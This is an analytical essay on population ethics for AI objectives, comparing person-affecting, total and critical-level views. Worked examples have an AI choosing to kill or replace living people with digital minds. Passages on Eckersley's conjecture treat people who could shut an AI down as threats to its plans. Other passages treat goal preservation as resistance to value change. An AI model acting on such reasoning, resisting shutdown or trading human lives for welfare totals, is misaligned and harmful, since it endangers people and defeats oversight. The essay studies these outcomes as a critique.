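- Adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives (the Sadistic Conclusion).
- An equal population can be worse than one of the same size with less total welfare and more inequality.
- A population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off than their counterpart in the other.
- It can be bad to add some people, but better to add a larger group who are worse off.
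- No number of excellent new lives can make up for lowering one person from a life barely worth living to one slightly below zero.

The total view has the first implication. A view with a critical level of 3 has the second, because it counts good lives below that level as losses. The function that counts only the original million people has the fourth implication, because it ranks those people at 100 above a different million at 101.

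Another of the theorems has a short proof that we can follow with numbers like Huemer's. It uses four conditions:

1. Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Suppose A is such a population, so that A is at least as good as Z.
2. Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and adding people with good lives doesn't make a population worse. So A+ is not worse than A.
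3. Inequality Aversion: for any group at a high level, we can add enough people at a low level that equality at some level in between is at least as good. Suppose a hundred million people at 2 are at least as good as A+, which has the same total.
4. Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population in which everyone is better off than everyone in another population of the same size is better. So Z is better than a hundred million people at 2.

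If the ordering is complete, the last three conditions imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the first. Each of the four functions avoids the contradiction by violating at least one condition.

| Function | Condition that fails in this example |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Quality |
| Average welfare | Dominance Addition |
| Total above a critical level of 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Total welfare of the original million | Inequality Aversion |

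Thomas thinks these theorems show that population ethics is difficult, but don't prove that a satisfactory theory is impossible. In his view, the inequality condition doesn't capture what egalitarians care about, and some of the proofs rely on a questionable assumption that we can move from high welfare to low welfare in small steps. He compares many of the proofs to the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap. If "better" is vague, we might resist a chain of comparisons without being able to say where it fails.

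However, appealing to vagueness doesn't work for every attempt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose each extra good life adds the same amount of value, but A is better than any number of lives barely worth living. Let Z+ be a world like Z with ten times as many people, and compare Z+ for certain with a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of Z. If an expected-utility maximizer prefers the certainty, the difference in value it sees between A and Z must be less than 100 times the difference between Z+ and Z. But a world like Z+ with a trillion times as many people is better than Z by about a trillion times that difference, so it must also be better than A, which contradicts the supposition.

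To avoid this, the agent would have to prefer the gamble however small the chance of A, which violates continuity. Thomas gives a version of this argument against a view of Parfit's. Here coherence does rule out an otherwise attractive position, but only for someone who already thinks that extra happy lives have value.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objectives that rank every possible outcome. Combining the competing goals doesn't solve the problem. If we score a world by its total welfare in millions plus ten times its average, A scores 1,100 and Z only 330, but a billion people at 3 would score 3,030. Learning the objective from people doesn't help either if the result is still a complete ordering. Eckersley also notes that pooling the preferences of existing people may already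 commit an AI to a more person-affecting ethics.

His first proposal is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that an AI can't escape a cyclic impossibility theorem by leaving only one pair in the cycle unranked. If the AI ranks Z above A+ and A+ above A, transitivity requires it to rank Z above A, so at least two of the three pairs must stay unranked.

Critical ranges meet this condition and may be hard to avoid. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) shows that if incomplete social preferences satisfy independence, a principle similar to Pareto and some basic axioms, they must compare populations using a set of critical levels. An AI built on Eckersley's proposal would then have to accept the greedy neutrality that worried Broome, or give up one of those axioms.

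His second proposal is to give the AI a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that one world is better than another. In a cycle of *n* intuitions, every complete ordering violates at least one, so the probabilities of violating each intuition add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/*n* or more.

Suppose an AI gives a probability of one third to each of the three rankings that remove Huemer's cycle by reversing a single judgment. Each intuition then has a one-third chance of being wrong, which meets the lower bound, and a two-thirds chance of being right. If the AI compared the worlds two at a time and always picked the one more likely to be better, it would choose A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z. These choices form the original cycle, so the AI could again be money-pumped.

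Maximizing expected value avoids the cycle but removes the benefit of uncertainty. If an AI gives equal probability to the total view and to a view with a critical level of 3, averaging their values is equivalent to using a critical level of 1.5. The AI values A at 98.5 million, A+ at 50 million and Z at 150 million, so it chooses Z. Its ordering is complete again, and Arrhenius's theorems apply to it.

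Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing at random among the options that are reasonably likely to be best, or asking for human supervision unless one option is ahead by a set margin. In the three-way case, any margin above one third would lead the AI to ask. Asking is sensible when people have time to answer, though Eckersley acknowledges that supervisors who compare options one pair at a time will run into the same conflicts. Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it leaves the world with whatever population would exist by default. Eckersley calls deciding how to act the largest difficulty for partially ordered objectives and doesn't claim to have an ideal answer.

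He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives.

Uncertainty about population ethics seems unlikely to provide that protection by itself. An AI unsure whether the critical level is 0 or 3 could still want control over who comes to exist, because control would be useful either way. People who could shut the AI down might threaten its plans at both levels and would then fall under the exception in the second conjecture.

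## Whether reflection would count the restriction as an error

Several person-affecting rankings are coherent, so an AI would need a reason other than coherence to give one up. Reflection might supply one, depending on the standard the AI used to judge its values. An AI with a fixed goal can judge a change only by how well it would serve that goal. An AI that extrapolates human values would judge it by what people would want after more thought, and an AI that seeks moral truth would judge it by which moral theory is correct.

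### An AI with a fixed goal

An AI that chooses actions for their consequences will normally keep its goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains this with the example of Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects he would commit murders after taking it, and he judges that outcome by his current values. Similarly, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible won't turn itself into one that wants something else, because there would then be fewer paperclips.

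An AI that counts only the original million people in Huemer's worlds is in the same position. It prefers not to adopt the total view, because doing so would lead it to choose Z instead of A+, leaving those people with 98 million fewer units of welfare. A total utilitarian AI also prefers not to adopt the restriction, because doing so would lead it to choose A+ instead of Z, making total welfare 100 million units lower.

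*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines its title as a property that can take several forms, each of which a self-modifying AI would keep if it had it. A poor grasp of general relativity doesn't qualify, because false beliefs about physics interfere with many goals, and an AI that improves itself will probably correct them without anyone planning for this. Ignoring newcomers doesn't interfere with helping the original million, just as wanting paperclips doesn't interfere with making them. The AI could read all the philosophy on the restriction, and even conclude that it is false as a moral theory, and still have no reason to act differently.

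A presentist AI would still have reason to correct mistakes in how it pursues its goal. If it had stopped counting someone it believed was dead and then learned that doctors could revive them, it would count them again. Even the rewrite in Dai's argument is a correction of this kind, since the AI changes its goal to serve the people it already counts.

An AI that wants to keep its goal may still lose it. As Arbital notes, a less advanced AI might not understand which changes to itself would preserve its goal. It could lose the restriction by accident, and would then have a reason to protect whatever goal replaced it.

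If the goal is inconsistent from the start, the AI has no single goal to preserve. An AI with Huemer's cycle would object to every repair, and if it made one anyway, the result would depend on its procedure. For example, it might consider the comparisons one at a time and make each judgment permanent, unless transitivity and its earlier judgments had already settled that comparison.

| Comparison considered last | Judgments the AI keeps | Final ranking, best first |
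|---|---|---|
| A and Z | A+ over A, Z over A+ | Z, A+, A |
| A+ and Z | A+ over A, A over Z | A+, A, Z |
| A and A+ | Z over A+, A over Z | A, Z, A+ |

If the order were random, the AI would have a one-in-three chance of reaching the total view's ranking. That ranking wouldn't commit the AI to the total view, because it fits any critical level from zero to about 1. If the AI instead dropped its weakest judgment, the result would depend on how strongly it held each one. Either way, it would have a consistent ranking and a reason to keep it, even if it reached that ranking arbitrarily.

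### An AI that extrapolates human values

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that these properties don't correct themselves, but pointed out that designers don't have to get them all right in advance. They could build an AI that defers to people's judgments, or to the judgments people would reach after reflection. Such an AI could treat a person-affecting restriction as provisional and drop it if it concluded that people would reject it after more thought.

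People's conclusions would depend on how they resolve conflicts between their intuitions. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the indifference methods described earlier, discusses one such conflict in *Integral versus differential ethics*. He thinks most people start out believing that adding happy lives is good, that sharing happiness more fairly does no harm overall, and that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. The mere addition paradox shows that these beliefs conflict.

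For example, a population of a million people at welfare level 100 could gain another million at 20 and then share welfare equally, leaving two million people at 60. Each later round doubles the population by adding people at a fifth of the current level, then shares welfare equally again. Every round raises total welfare by 20%, but after ten rounds there are about a billion people at 0.6.

Someone who reasons step by step (Armstrong's "differential" reasoning) accepts the final world because each step seemed right, while someone who reasons globally ("integral" reasoning) rejects it and infers that at least one step was wrong. Armstrong leans towards global reasoning here, but he admits in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* that there may be nothing special about the step we reject. For example, a rule against letting everyone's welfare fall below 10 would block the fifth round,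 although that round is no different in kind from the four before it.

A procedure could therefore keep the judgment against the final world without keeping the restriction. It could count new happy people as an improvement and still rule out the fifth round. Presentism already rules out the first round, because the original million fall from 100 to 60.

Armstrong argues that person-affecting views have problems because they try to fix a global problem with local tools. He objects that they permit people to have a child whose life will be miserable, and to ignore future generations if we randomize who is conceived. These objections hold against some versions of the view, but an asymmetry about miserable lives avoids the first and a wide view can avoid the second.

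One commenter described the choice in terms of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. In the commenter's version of the paradox, people must give up one of five beliefs: three premises, transitivity, or their rejection of the conclusion. If nothing favoured one of these over the others, they would keep their rejection of the conclusion four times out of five. But people hold some of these beliefs more firmly than others, so an AI that extrapolates their values needs a way to weigh them. It could, for example, count every principle equally or give priority to transitivity.

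Armstrong suggests letting global criteria override local ones, such as self-consistency, when an AI's reasoning has gone too far. He concedes that global criteria are usually less elegant and harder to justify.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives his reason for wanting an override. It discusses processes that revise a set of values until, by those values, no further change would be an improvement. Such a process starts from people's intuitions, but the test for stopping doesn't refer to them, so the result could be consistent and still horrify those people. There may also be many possible stopping points.

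Errors make this worse, because a process that reaches a consistent state by mistake stays there. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Abandoning one of these values is a much easier way to become consistent, and an abandoned value is unlikely to return. If each round of reflection had a 1% chance of dropping neutrality about new people by mistake, for example, it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rounds. But concern for newcomers could be lost in the same way. Reflection could easily reach consistency by dropping neutrality and adopting the total view, or by dropping concern for newcomers and adopting a fixed list.

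One of Armstrong's proposed safeguards would require the final values to be about as complex as human values, which might count against both of those simple endings. However, a commenter pointed out that someone who stops applying different moral rules to people of different races makes their morality simpler and more consistent, and hardly anyone would call that a loss. The process itself was supposed to determine whether the distinction between existing and possible people is like a racial distinction or is a value worth keeping.

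### An AI that is uncertain between moral theories

An AI that seeks moral truth would treat the restriction as a hypothesis, and might have to act before knowing whether it was true. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) studies what happens if the AI ranks its options by expected moral value. To calculate this for an option, the AI multiplies the value each theory gives the option by how likely it thinks that theory is to be true, then adds the results.

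For example, an AI might have 95% credence in presentism and 5% in the total view. It can take one unit of welfare from each of a million existing people to create some new people at welfare level 50. If both theories equally value a unit of welfare for an existing person, the change has the following values, in millions.

| New people | Presentism | Total view | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
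| 100,000 | −1 | +4 | −0.75 |
| 1 million | −1 | +49 | +1.5 |
| 100 million | −1 | +4,999 | +249 |

The AI follows the total view whenever it can create more than 400,000 people, even though it thinks that view is almost certainly false. In general, if existing people lose *L* units in total, each new person has welfare *w*, and the AI has credence *p* in the total view, it will create the new people when their number exceeds *L*/(*pw*). A lower credence raises this threshold, but it stays finite as long as the credence is above zero.

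Greaves and Ord prove similar results for a wider group of theories, including the average view and necessitarianism. They leave out actualism and theories with cyclic or incomplete rankings. As the number of possible people grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the amount at stake on the rival theories stays bounded.

They also give a more realistic example. If humanity expects to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, there will be 70 trillion future people. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 is then worth 700 million lives in expectation. If this costs the present generation 0.1% of its lifetime welfare, that loss is equivalent to 7 million lives. The sacrifice is therefore a net gain of 693 million lives on the total view and a loss of 7 million on a person-affecting view, a ratio of 99 to 1. The AI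 will make the sacrifice if its credence in the total view is more than about 1% of its credence in the person-affecting view. For a programme to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio is about 100 million to 1.

Neutrality has the least influence when creating someone affects no one else. If the AI can create Alice at welfare level 100 in such a case, presentism assigns the same value to creating her and not creating her, so it doesn't affect the choice. An AI with 99.9% credence in presentism and 0.1% in the total view would therefore create her.

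The AI in these examples can act as though the restriction were false without having found an error in it, and its credence in the restriction can stay at 95%. Designers who gave an AI a strong but less than certain belief in a person-affecting view, and told it to maximize expected moral value, might get almost none of the protection they wanted.

The dominant theory need not be the total view. If the AI also has some credence in theories with higher critical levels, it will in effect use the credence-weighted average of the critical levels, as Greaves and Ord point out. With 10% credence in the total view, whose critical level is 0, and 10% in a theory with a critical level of 150, the average is 75. The AI would then want to create people with a welfare level of 100, but would make large sacrifices to prevent the existence of many people with a welfare level of 50.

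*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) describes another route to similar verdicts that doesn't involve moral uncertainty. It shows that many theories that don't simply add up the value of each life behave like additive theories when there is a large population that our choices don't affect. If there are already a billion people at level 10, for example, adding someone raises the average only if that person's welfare is above 10, so the average view acts like a critical-level view with the level set at 10. This doesn't affect presentism, which gives new people no weight however many others exist.

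One objection to expected moral value is that different theories may have no common unit of value. The table assumes that a unit of welfare for someone who already exists has the same value under presentism and the total view. This is natural, because the two theories seem to differ only in whose welfare counts. But if each of those units were worth a thousand times more under presentism, the ranking of options within presentism would be the same, and the AI would need about 380 million new people before it followed the total view.

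We could instead scale the theories so that each has the same difference in value between the best and worst available options. If the AI had only two options, the theory with more credence would then always win, and the presentist AI would keep the restriction. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that it is unclear whether the total view would dominate in practice under scaling methods of this general type. A disadvantage of scaling by the available options is that the AI's choice between two options can depend on which others are available.

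The other main objection is that expected moral value is fanatical, because it lets a tiny credence in a theory control the agent's behaviour if enough is at stake according to that theory. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. However little you believe him, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

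Greaves and Ord think their realistic cases are closer to buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. They think population ethics is difficult enough that an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or a critical-level view. They find it harder to defend the implication that, for any happy population, the AI would prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely above its combined critical level. This follows even if its credence in such views is far below 1%, which makes the case more like the mugging. They accept that some readers will reasonably see their results as a reason to reject expected moral value altogether.

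Under a different rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever theory it has most credence in. This would stop small credences in rival theories from overriding the restriction, but the result depends on how we count theories. An AI with 45% credence in the total view, 30% in presentism and 25% in necessitarianism would follow the total view. But if we treat presentism and necessitarianism as two versions of one person-affecting theory, that theory has 55% and the AI would follow it instead.

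An AI can't necessarily fix a bad rule for handling uncertainty by reflecting on it. Yudkowsky lists susceptibility to Pascal's mugging among the flaws that might survive self-improvement, since a susceptible agent may not see it as a flaw.

### Whether evolution explains the intuition away

Reflection could also change an AI's credence in the restriction itself. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origin of our values to challenge our reasons for holding them. If you learned that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any justification for it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped our values without regard to whether they were true.

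We can easily construct an evolutionary debunking argument against the restriction. Our ancestors gained from caring about people who could help or harm them, and merely possible people could do neither. We might therefore find it natural to ignore possible people even if they mattered. But natural selection also favours creatures that want children, so we could use the same kind of argument to explain away the intuition that creating happy people is good. We wouldn't expect natural selection to produce neutrality about having children, which arguably makes that neutrality harder to debunk.

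A successful debunking argument would remove support for the restriction but wouldn't show that the total view was true. That might still change what the AI does if it maximises expected moral value. If the argument raised its credence in the total view from 5% to 40%, the number of new people needed to outweigh the existing million's loss would fall from 400,000 to 50,000. As Dale and Saad point out, an agent that follows My Favourite Theory changes its behaviour only if the argument changes which theory it finds most credible.

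Designers might try to keep such arguments away from the AI. Dale and Saad doubt that this would work, because the premises are scattered across large datasets, and an AI that noticed the gap might infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. If the AI first encountered the arguments after training, its values could change once people were already relying on it. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be no safer, because many are bad.

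Training an AI to accept only good arguments for changing its values could also go wrong. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Such an AI might also come to see priority for people who already exist as another form of tribalism. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether there is a good independent reason for the priority.

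### Why the restriction might not be an error

Lukas Gloor tries to provide such a reason in *Population ethics without axiology*. An axiology is a theory of what is valuable in itself. Gloor thinks nothing is, and that things are good only in relation to someone's interests or goals. This gives fairly clear guidance when we know who will exist. But when we are deciding whom to create, it isn't fixed how many people will have interests or what those interests will be, and existing people may want something different from what possible people would want. Gloor sees no neutral way to combine these perspectives into a single correct ranking.

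He compares "doing the most moral thing" to athletic fitness, which means different things for a sprinter and a marathon runner. An altruist may reasonably focus on existing people or give possible people equal weight. Everyone still has to follow a minimal morality of not being a jerk, which includes some consideration for the people they create. This might rule out creating Amy with welfare 1 when it would be just as easy to create Bobby with welfare 100, without requiring anyone to create either.

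Critics often complain that person-affecting views give bad answers about what is best for new people. Gloor replies that someone who holds such a view has already decided to put helping existing people first, so the view doesn't need a complete answer to that question.

If Gloor is right, an AI searching for the one true ranking of populations would find that there isn't one. It could then keep the restriction or adopt the total view without being mistaken, so its builders would still have to decide which it should follow. Thornley's case of the two levers is still an objection to Gloor's framework, because it concerns what an agent may do and doesn't assume that any outcome is valuable in itself. Minimal morality also doesn't supply the utilities that an expected-utility maximizer needs.

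Johann Frick (2020) gives a more specific defence in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and rejects the idea that well-being is something to promote wherever we can. If Alice will exist, we have reason to make her life go well, but this gives us no reason to bring her into existence. Like Narveson, Frick compares this to promising, where we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. We do have reason not to create someone miserable, because that person would exist and her life would go badly.

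Frick also wants to explain why we should create Bobby rather than Amy if we must create one of them. Under his Selection Requirement, we have reason to choose the person for whom we could better meet the standard that would apply once they existed. Since Bobby would have a much better life, we should choose him.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replies in *Against conditional beneficence* that Frick assumes the asymmetry instead of deriving it. Frick allows that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create her, even if she never exists. Chappell asks why the happiness she would enjoy can't likewise be a reason to create her. Both reasons would depend on her welfare in a world where she exists.

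Frick also objects that treating well-being as something to promote turns people into interchangeable containers for it. Chappell answers that utilitarians can value each person's well-being separately, rather than only as part of a total. He finds the comparison with promises offensive because it implies that a human life can make the world worse but never better, just as breaking a promise is bad but keeping one only avoids that badness.

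The Selection Requirement has a further problem if each person's standard depends on the best life available to that person. Suppose one possible child could reach a well-being of at most 60 and would reach it, while another could reach 100 but would reach only 95. The first child's life meets its standard and the second child's doesn't, so the requirement seems to favour the child who would be worse off. Using the same standard for everyone avoids this. But then, as Chappell argues, a happy chicken's life falls far short of the standard, although there is nothing to regret for the chicken's sake.

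Aaron (2022) argues that Frick's comparison with promising fails, and that acting for people's sake doesn't rule out reasons to create them. *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) finds his account more plausible than earlier ones but raises objections to it.

Chappell's criticism seems right, since Frick's argument gives someone who already thinks happy lives are worth creating no reason to change their mind. But the asymmetry could still be true even if Frick hasn't derived it from something else, and Chappell's own view starts from an intuition that Frick's supporters don't share. An AI that weighed these arguments fairly could remain uncertain, and its behaviour would then depend on its rule for acting under uncertainty.

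Designers could instead try to build conditional reasons into a fixed goal. The simplest way is to count each person's shortfall from some standard as a loss, and to count nothing if the person doesn't exist or meets the standard. The results then depend heavily on which standard the designers choose.

| Standard | No Alice | Alice at 10 | Alice at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life worth living (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
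| A very happy life (100) | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| The best life available to her | 0 | −90, or 0 if 10 is her best available | 0 |

With a standard of 0, the AI doesn't care whether Alice is slightly happy or very happy, even if she will exist either way. With a standard of 100, it would rather create no one than create her with a welfare of 10, even if that is the best life she could have, so it is no longer neutral about creating good lives. The last standard avoids both results, but it is harm minimization again, which is menu-dependent. The AI would have a reason to preserve either of the first two goals, because each gives every outcome a fixed value.

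## What each view would do with the people alive now

Several of the person-affecting views described so far would lead an AI to replace existing people with happier beings, at least when it has a third option.

### Three futures

Suppose an AI must choose among three futures. In A, the 8 billion people alive now have long and very good lives, and so do a trillion humans born later. In A+, all these humans are twice as well off because 10 trillion digital minds serve them, but the minds' lives are barely worth living. In B, the AI kills the 8 billion early, they have no descendants, and 11 trillion digital minds have wonderful lives. None of the digital minds is a copy of a human, so no human lives on as one.

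| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 1 trillion future humans | 1,000 | 2,000 | do not exist |
| 10 trillion digital minds | do not exist | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion further digital minds | do not exist | do not exist | 10,000 |
| Total welfare, in trillions | 1,008 | 2,026 | 110,000 |

The structure is that of Huemer's worlds, except that here the newcomers can end up far better off than the original people.

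| View | Choice | Welfare of each person alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | A+ | 2,000 |
| Necessitarianism, narrow version | A+ | 2,000 |
| Dasgupta's two-step rule, narrow version | A+ | 2,000 |
| Dasgupta's two-step rule, same-number version | A | 1,000 |
| Dasgupta's two-step rule, fully wide version | B | 10 |
| Harm minimization, with or without counterparts | B | 10 |
| Actualism, judging each option by the people in it | B | 10 |
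| Thomas's asymmetric theories | B | 10 |
| Total view | B | 10 |

Presentists count only people who exist now, and necessitarians count only people who exist in all three futures. Here both views count the same 8 billion people, whose combined welfare is 8 trillion in A, 16 trillion in A+ and 0.08 trillion in B.

Actualists of the kind in the table reject A because everyone in it would do better in A+. They reject A+ because the 10 trillion minds would gain 9,999 units each in B, which outweighs the humans' losses, even counting each future human's non-existence as a loss of 2,000. Everyone who exists in B does best there except the 8 billion people alive now, and the minds outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

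### How harm minimization leads to replacement

Harm minimizers can measure each person's shortfall against the best she herself could have had, or they can use the counterparts Meacham proposes. His rules match everyone who already exists with themselves, then pair as many of the remaining people as possible. If several pairings are possible, the rules use the one that gives the option the least harm.

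| Harm, in trillions | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person compared only with herself | 1,008 | 99,990 | 16 |
| Meacham's counterparts | 9,008 | 107,990 | 16 |

In the first row, A does so much harm because a trillion future humans each have 1,000 units less than they would have in A+. In B, these humans don't exist, so they have no shortfall. Killing the 8 billion does 16 trillion units of harm, which is less than 2% of the harm in A.

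If A+ were not available, A would do no harm by the first method and B would do about 8 trillion units, so the AI would choose A. Adding A+ makes it choose B instead, even though it would never choose A+ itself. With counterparts, the AI chooses B even when A+ is not available, because each future human in A has a counterpart with welfare 10,000 in B, so A does 9,000 trillion units of harm. Meacham introduced counterparts to explain why a girl should wait and have a happier child, but here they also favour replacing future humans with happier minds.

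### Rules that forbid trading lives for harm

Some theories seem designed to prevent this result. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) discusses "hard" versions of the asymmetry, on which creating good lives cannot justify harming people who exist independently of the choice. If we apply this idea to each pair of futures and count only the people who exist in both, the comparisons form a cycle.

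| Preferred future | Who exists in both futures | Margin, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | All the humans | 1,008 |
| B over A+ | The 8 billion and 10 trillion minds | 99,974 |
| A over B | The 8 billion | 8 |

Thomas resolves such cycles with the beatpath method from voting theory. One option can beat another through a chain of comparisons, and the chain is as strong as its weakest comparison. B beats A through A+ with a strength of 1,008, while A beats B directly with a strength of 8, so B wins. In Huemer's worlds the corresponding margins are 1, 100 and 97 million, and the same method selects A.

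The prohibition fails to protect the 8 billion because B beats A+ by benefiting minds that exist in both, so no rule against harming people to create others applies to that comparison. A later theory of Thomas's reaches the same verdict more simply. On that theory, one option beats another if it does less harm when only the two are compared and also has more total welfare, and an option is permissible if nothing beats it. A+ beats A, B beats A+, and neither A nor B beats the other, so only B is permissible.

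### Dasgupta's two steps

The economist Dasgupta (1988), in *Lives and well-being*, argued that non-existence is not a state that anyone can be in. Choices that affect how many people exist are therefore different in kind from choices about a fixed number, and we shouldn't expect a single ethical ordering to cover both. A rule based on his later work keeps the two apart:

1. Discard any future that is worse than another with the same number of people.
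2. From what is left, choose whatever is best for the people who will exist in any case.

A+ and B both contain 11.008 trillion people, and B has far more welfare, so the first step discards A+. The second step selects A over B because the 8 billion people have welfare levels of 1,000 each in A and 10 each in B.

We can defend this choice from the point of view of the people alive now. If they chose A+, they would create 10 trillion minds with poor lives in order to live in luxury themselves, and those minds could fairly complain that B was available. If they choose A instead, they give up 1,000 units each but create no badly treated minds. The future humans also give up 1,000 units each, but the rule doesn't count their loss at the second step.

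A narrow version of the rule discards a future only if it is worse than another with exactly the same people. A+ and B don't contain the same people, since one has a trillion future humans and the other has a trillion extra minds. The first step therefore discards nothing, and the second selects A+. A fully wide version changes the second step to include newcomers, up to the number that every remaining future contains, at the newcomers' average welfare. With a trillion newcomers included, A is worth 1,008 trillion and B about 10,000 trillion, so the AI chooses B.

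The same-number version is also fragile. If B contained one more mind, it would no longer have the same number of people as A+, so the first step would discard nothing and the rule would select A+. A natural repair is to discard any future that several plausible theories agree is worse than another. But if those theories are the total and average views, the repair discards A as well, because B has both the highest total welfare and the highest average (about 9,993, compared with 1,000 in A and 184 in A+). If we use a range of critical levels instead, the repair keeps A only if the range extends above about 10,900, which is higher than anyone's welfare in any of the futures.

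### What protects existing people and what it costs

Presentism and necessitarianism protect the 8 billion by giving no weight to anyone else's welfare. A presentist AI would refuse to take one unit of welfare from one living person, even to raise the welfare of all 10 trillion minds from 1 to 10,000. Without an asymmetry about miserable lives, it would also choose A+ if the minds had welfare −1,000. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that a strict view of this kind gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and may give us a reason not to if doing so would make us worse off.

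Even the people who count are protected only as a group. A presentist AI would kill a billion of them early if that let it raise the other seven billion to 3,000, because the group's total would be about 21 trillion, compared with 16 trillion in A+.

The protection can also end. If A were unavailable, the 10 trillion minds would exist whatever the AI chose, so a necessitarian AI would count them. It would value A+ at 26 trillion and B at about 100,000 trillion, and choose B. A presentist AI would choose A+, but it would count the minds once they existed, unless it had already fixed its list of who counts, which would make their treatment permanent.

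A more moderate AI could count everyone but give existing people extra weight. It would prefer A+ to B only if it gave one unit of welfare for an existing person as much weight as about 6,800 units for anyone else.

### How much welfare digital minds could have

The welfare levels in the example are invented, but they are not obviously exaggerated. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, lists nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these involve supporting more minds. Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow to the limit of the available hardware in a fraction of a human lifetime. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

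Minds could also run faster on computers, where signals travel much faster than in nerves. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that, given enough hardware, minds with human abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Extra speed takes extra hardware, so it doesn't simply multiply the other savings. But speed matters particularly for person-affecting views, because the benefit can go to a mind that already exists. A presentist AI has to count any such minds that exist when it makes its choice, and they may be able to use resources better than any human.

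Other advantages depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which reduce people's enjoyment of things over time. They might also create pleasures as intense as the worst pain. Natural selection favored intense pain more strongly, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If welfare is getting what you want, a mind could want only that at least fourteen stars exist. It could perhaps also have superhumanly strong desires, but utility functions alone can't establish this, because they measure a preference's strength only relative to the agent's other preferences. If welfare includes knowledge, friendship or achievement, minds might exceed us in those too. Very small or very large minds might also produce more welfare than human-sized ones with the same resources.

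Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this would be about 99.99% as good as the best outcome. It would also be perhaps more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because advanced technology would make even a 0.01% share enormous.

An AI that maximizes total welfare would reject the compromise if it lowered the total even slightly. Suppose the AI could give up 0.01% of the minds in B, losing 11 trillion units of welfare, and use the resources to restore the 8 billion people to 1,000 units each. The people would gain about 8 trillion units. The AI would refuse because the total would fall by about 3 trillion out of 110,000 trillion. If the same resources could raise the people to 1,800 each, they would gain more than 14 trillion and the AI would agree.

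A harm-minimizing AI would accept even the first version, since creating fewer minds harms nobody and the existing people would be better off than in B. But it would prefer an outcome, if it were available, where the existing people had 2,000 each and nobody else ever came into existence, because then there would be no harm at all.

### When only bad new lives count

The same preference for an empty future arises more directly if an AI counts bad new lives as losses and good ones as nothing. Suppose that a trillion future humans would have welfare 1,000, except for one in a thousand, who would have −100. Their total welfare would be almost 999 trillion, but the AI would count only the billion bad lives, a loss of 0.1 trillion. It would prevent all the births unless having descendants made each existing person at least 12.5 units better off.

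More generally, if *n* new people each have a probability *p* of a life at −*w*, the AI expects to lose *npw* by creating them, however good the other lives are. This loss grows with *n*, while the amount existing people can lose is limited. Lowering each of the 8 billion people alive now from 1,000 to 10 is a total loss of about 8 trillion units. If killing them were the only reliable way to prevent a trillion births, and bad lives were at −100, the AI would kill them if *p* were above about 8%. For a hundred trillion births, the threshold would be about 0.08%.

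One alternative is to let good new lives cancel out bad ones without ever counting as a gain. The trillion births would then be neutral, because the good lives far outweigh the bad. But an AI with this goal might have a strong reason to create happy minds whenever the future looked bad overall. If the AI couldn't prevent a trillion minds from having welfare −10 each, it could cancel the loss by creating a billion minds with welfare 10,000 each. To do so, it would be willing to take up to 1,250 units of welfare from each existing person, which is more than they have in A.

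Meacham accepts the asymmetry and offers several replies to the charge that it requires us to let humanity die out. One is that our reaction to extinction may reflect other concerns, such as a right to have children or the value of our species. Another is that deciding not to have a child also sets off a long chain of consequences, and there is no reason to expect those to be less harmful than the consequences of having one. This reply works for a couple but is less convincing for an AI that could prevent all future births.

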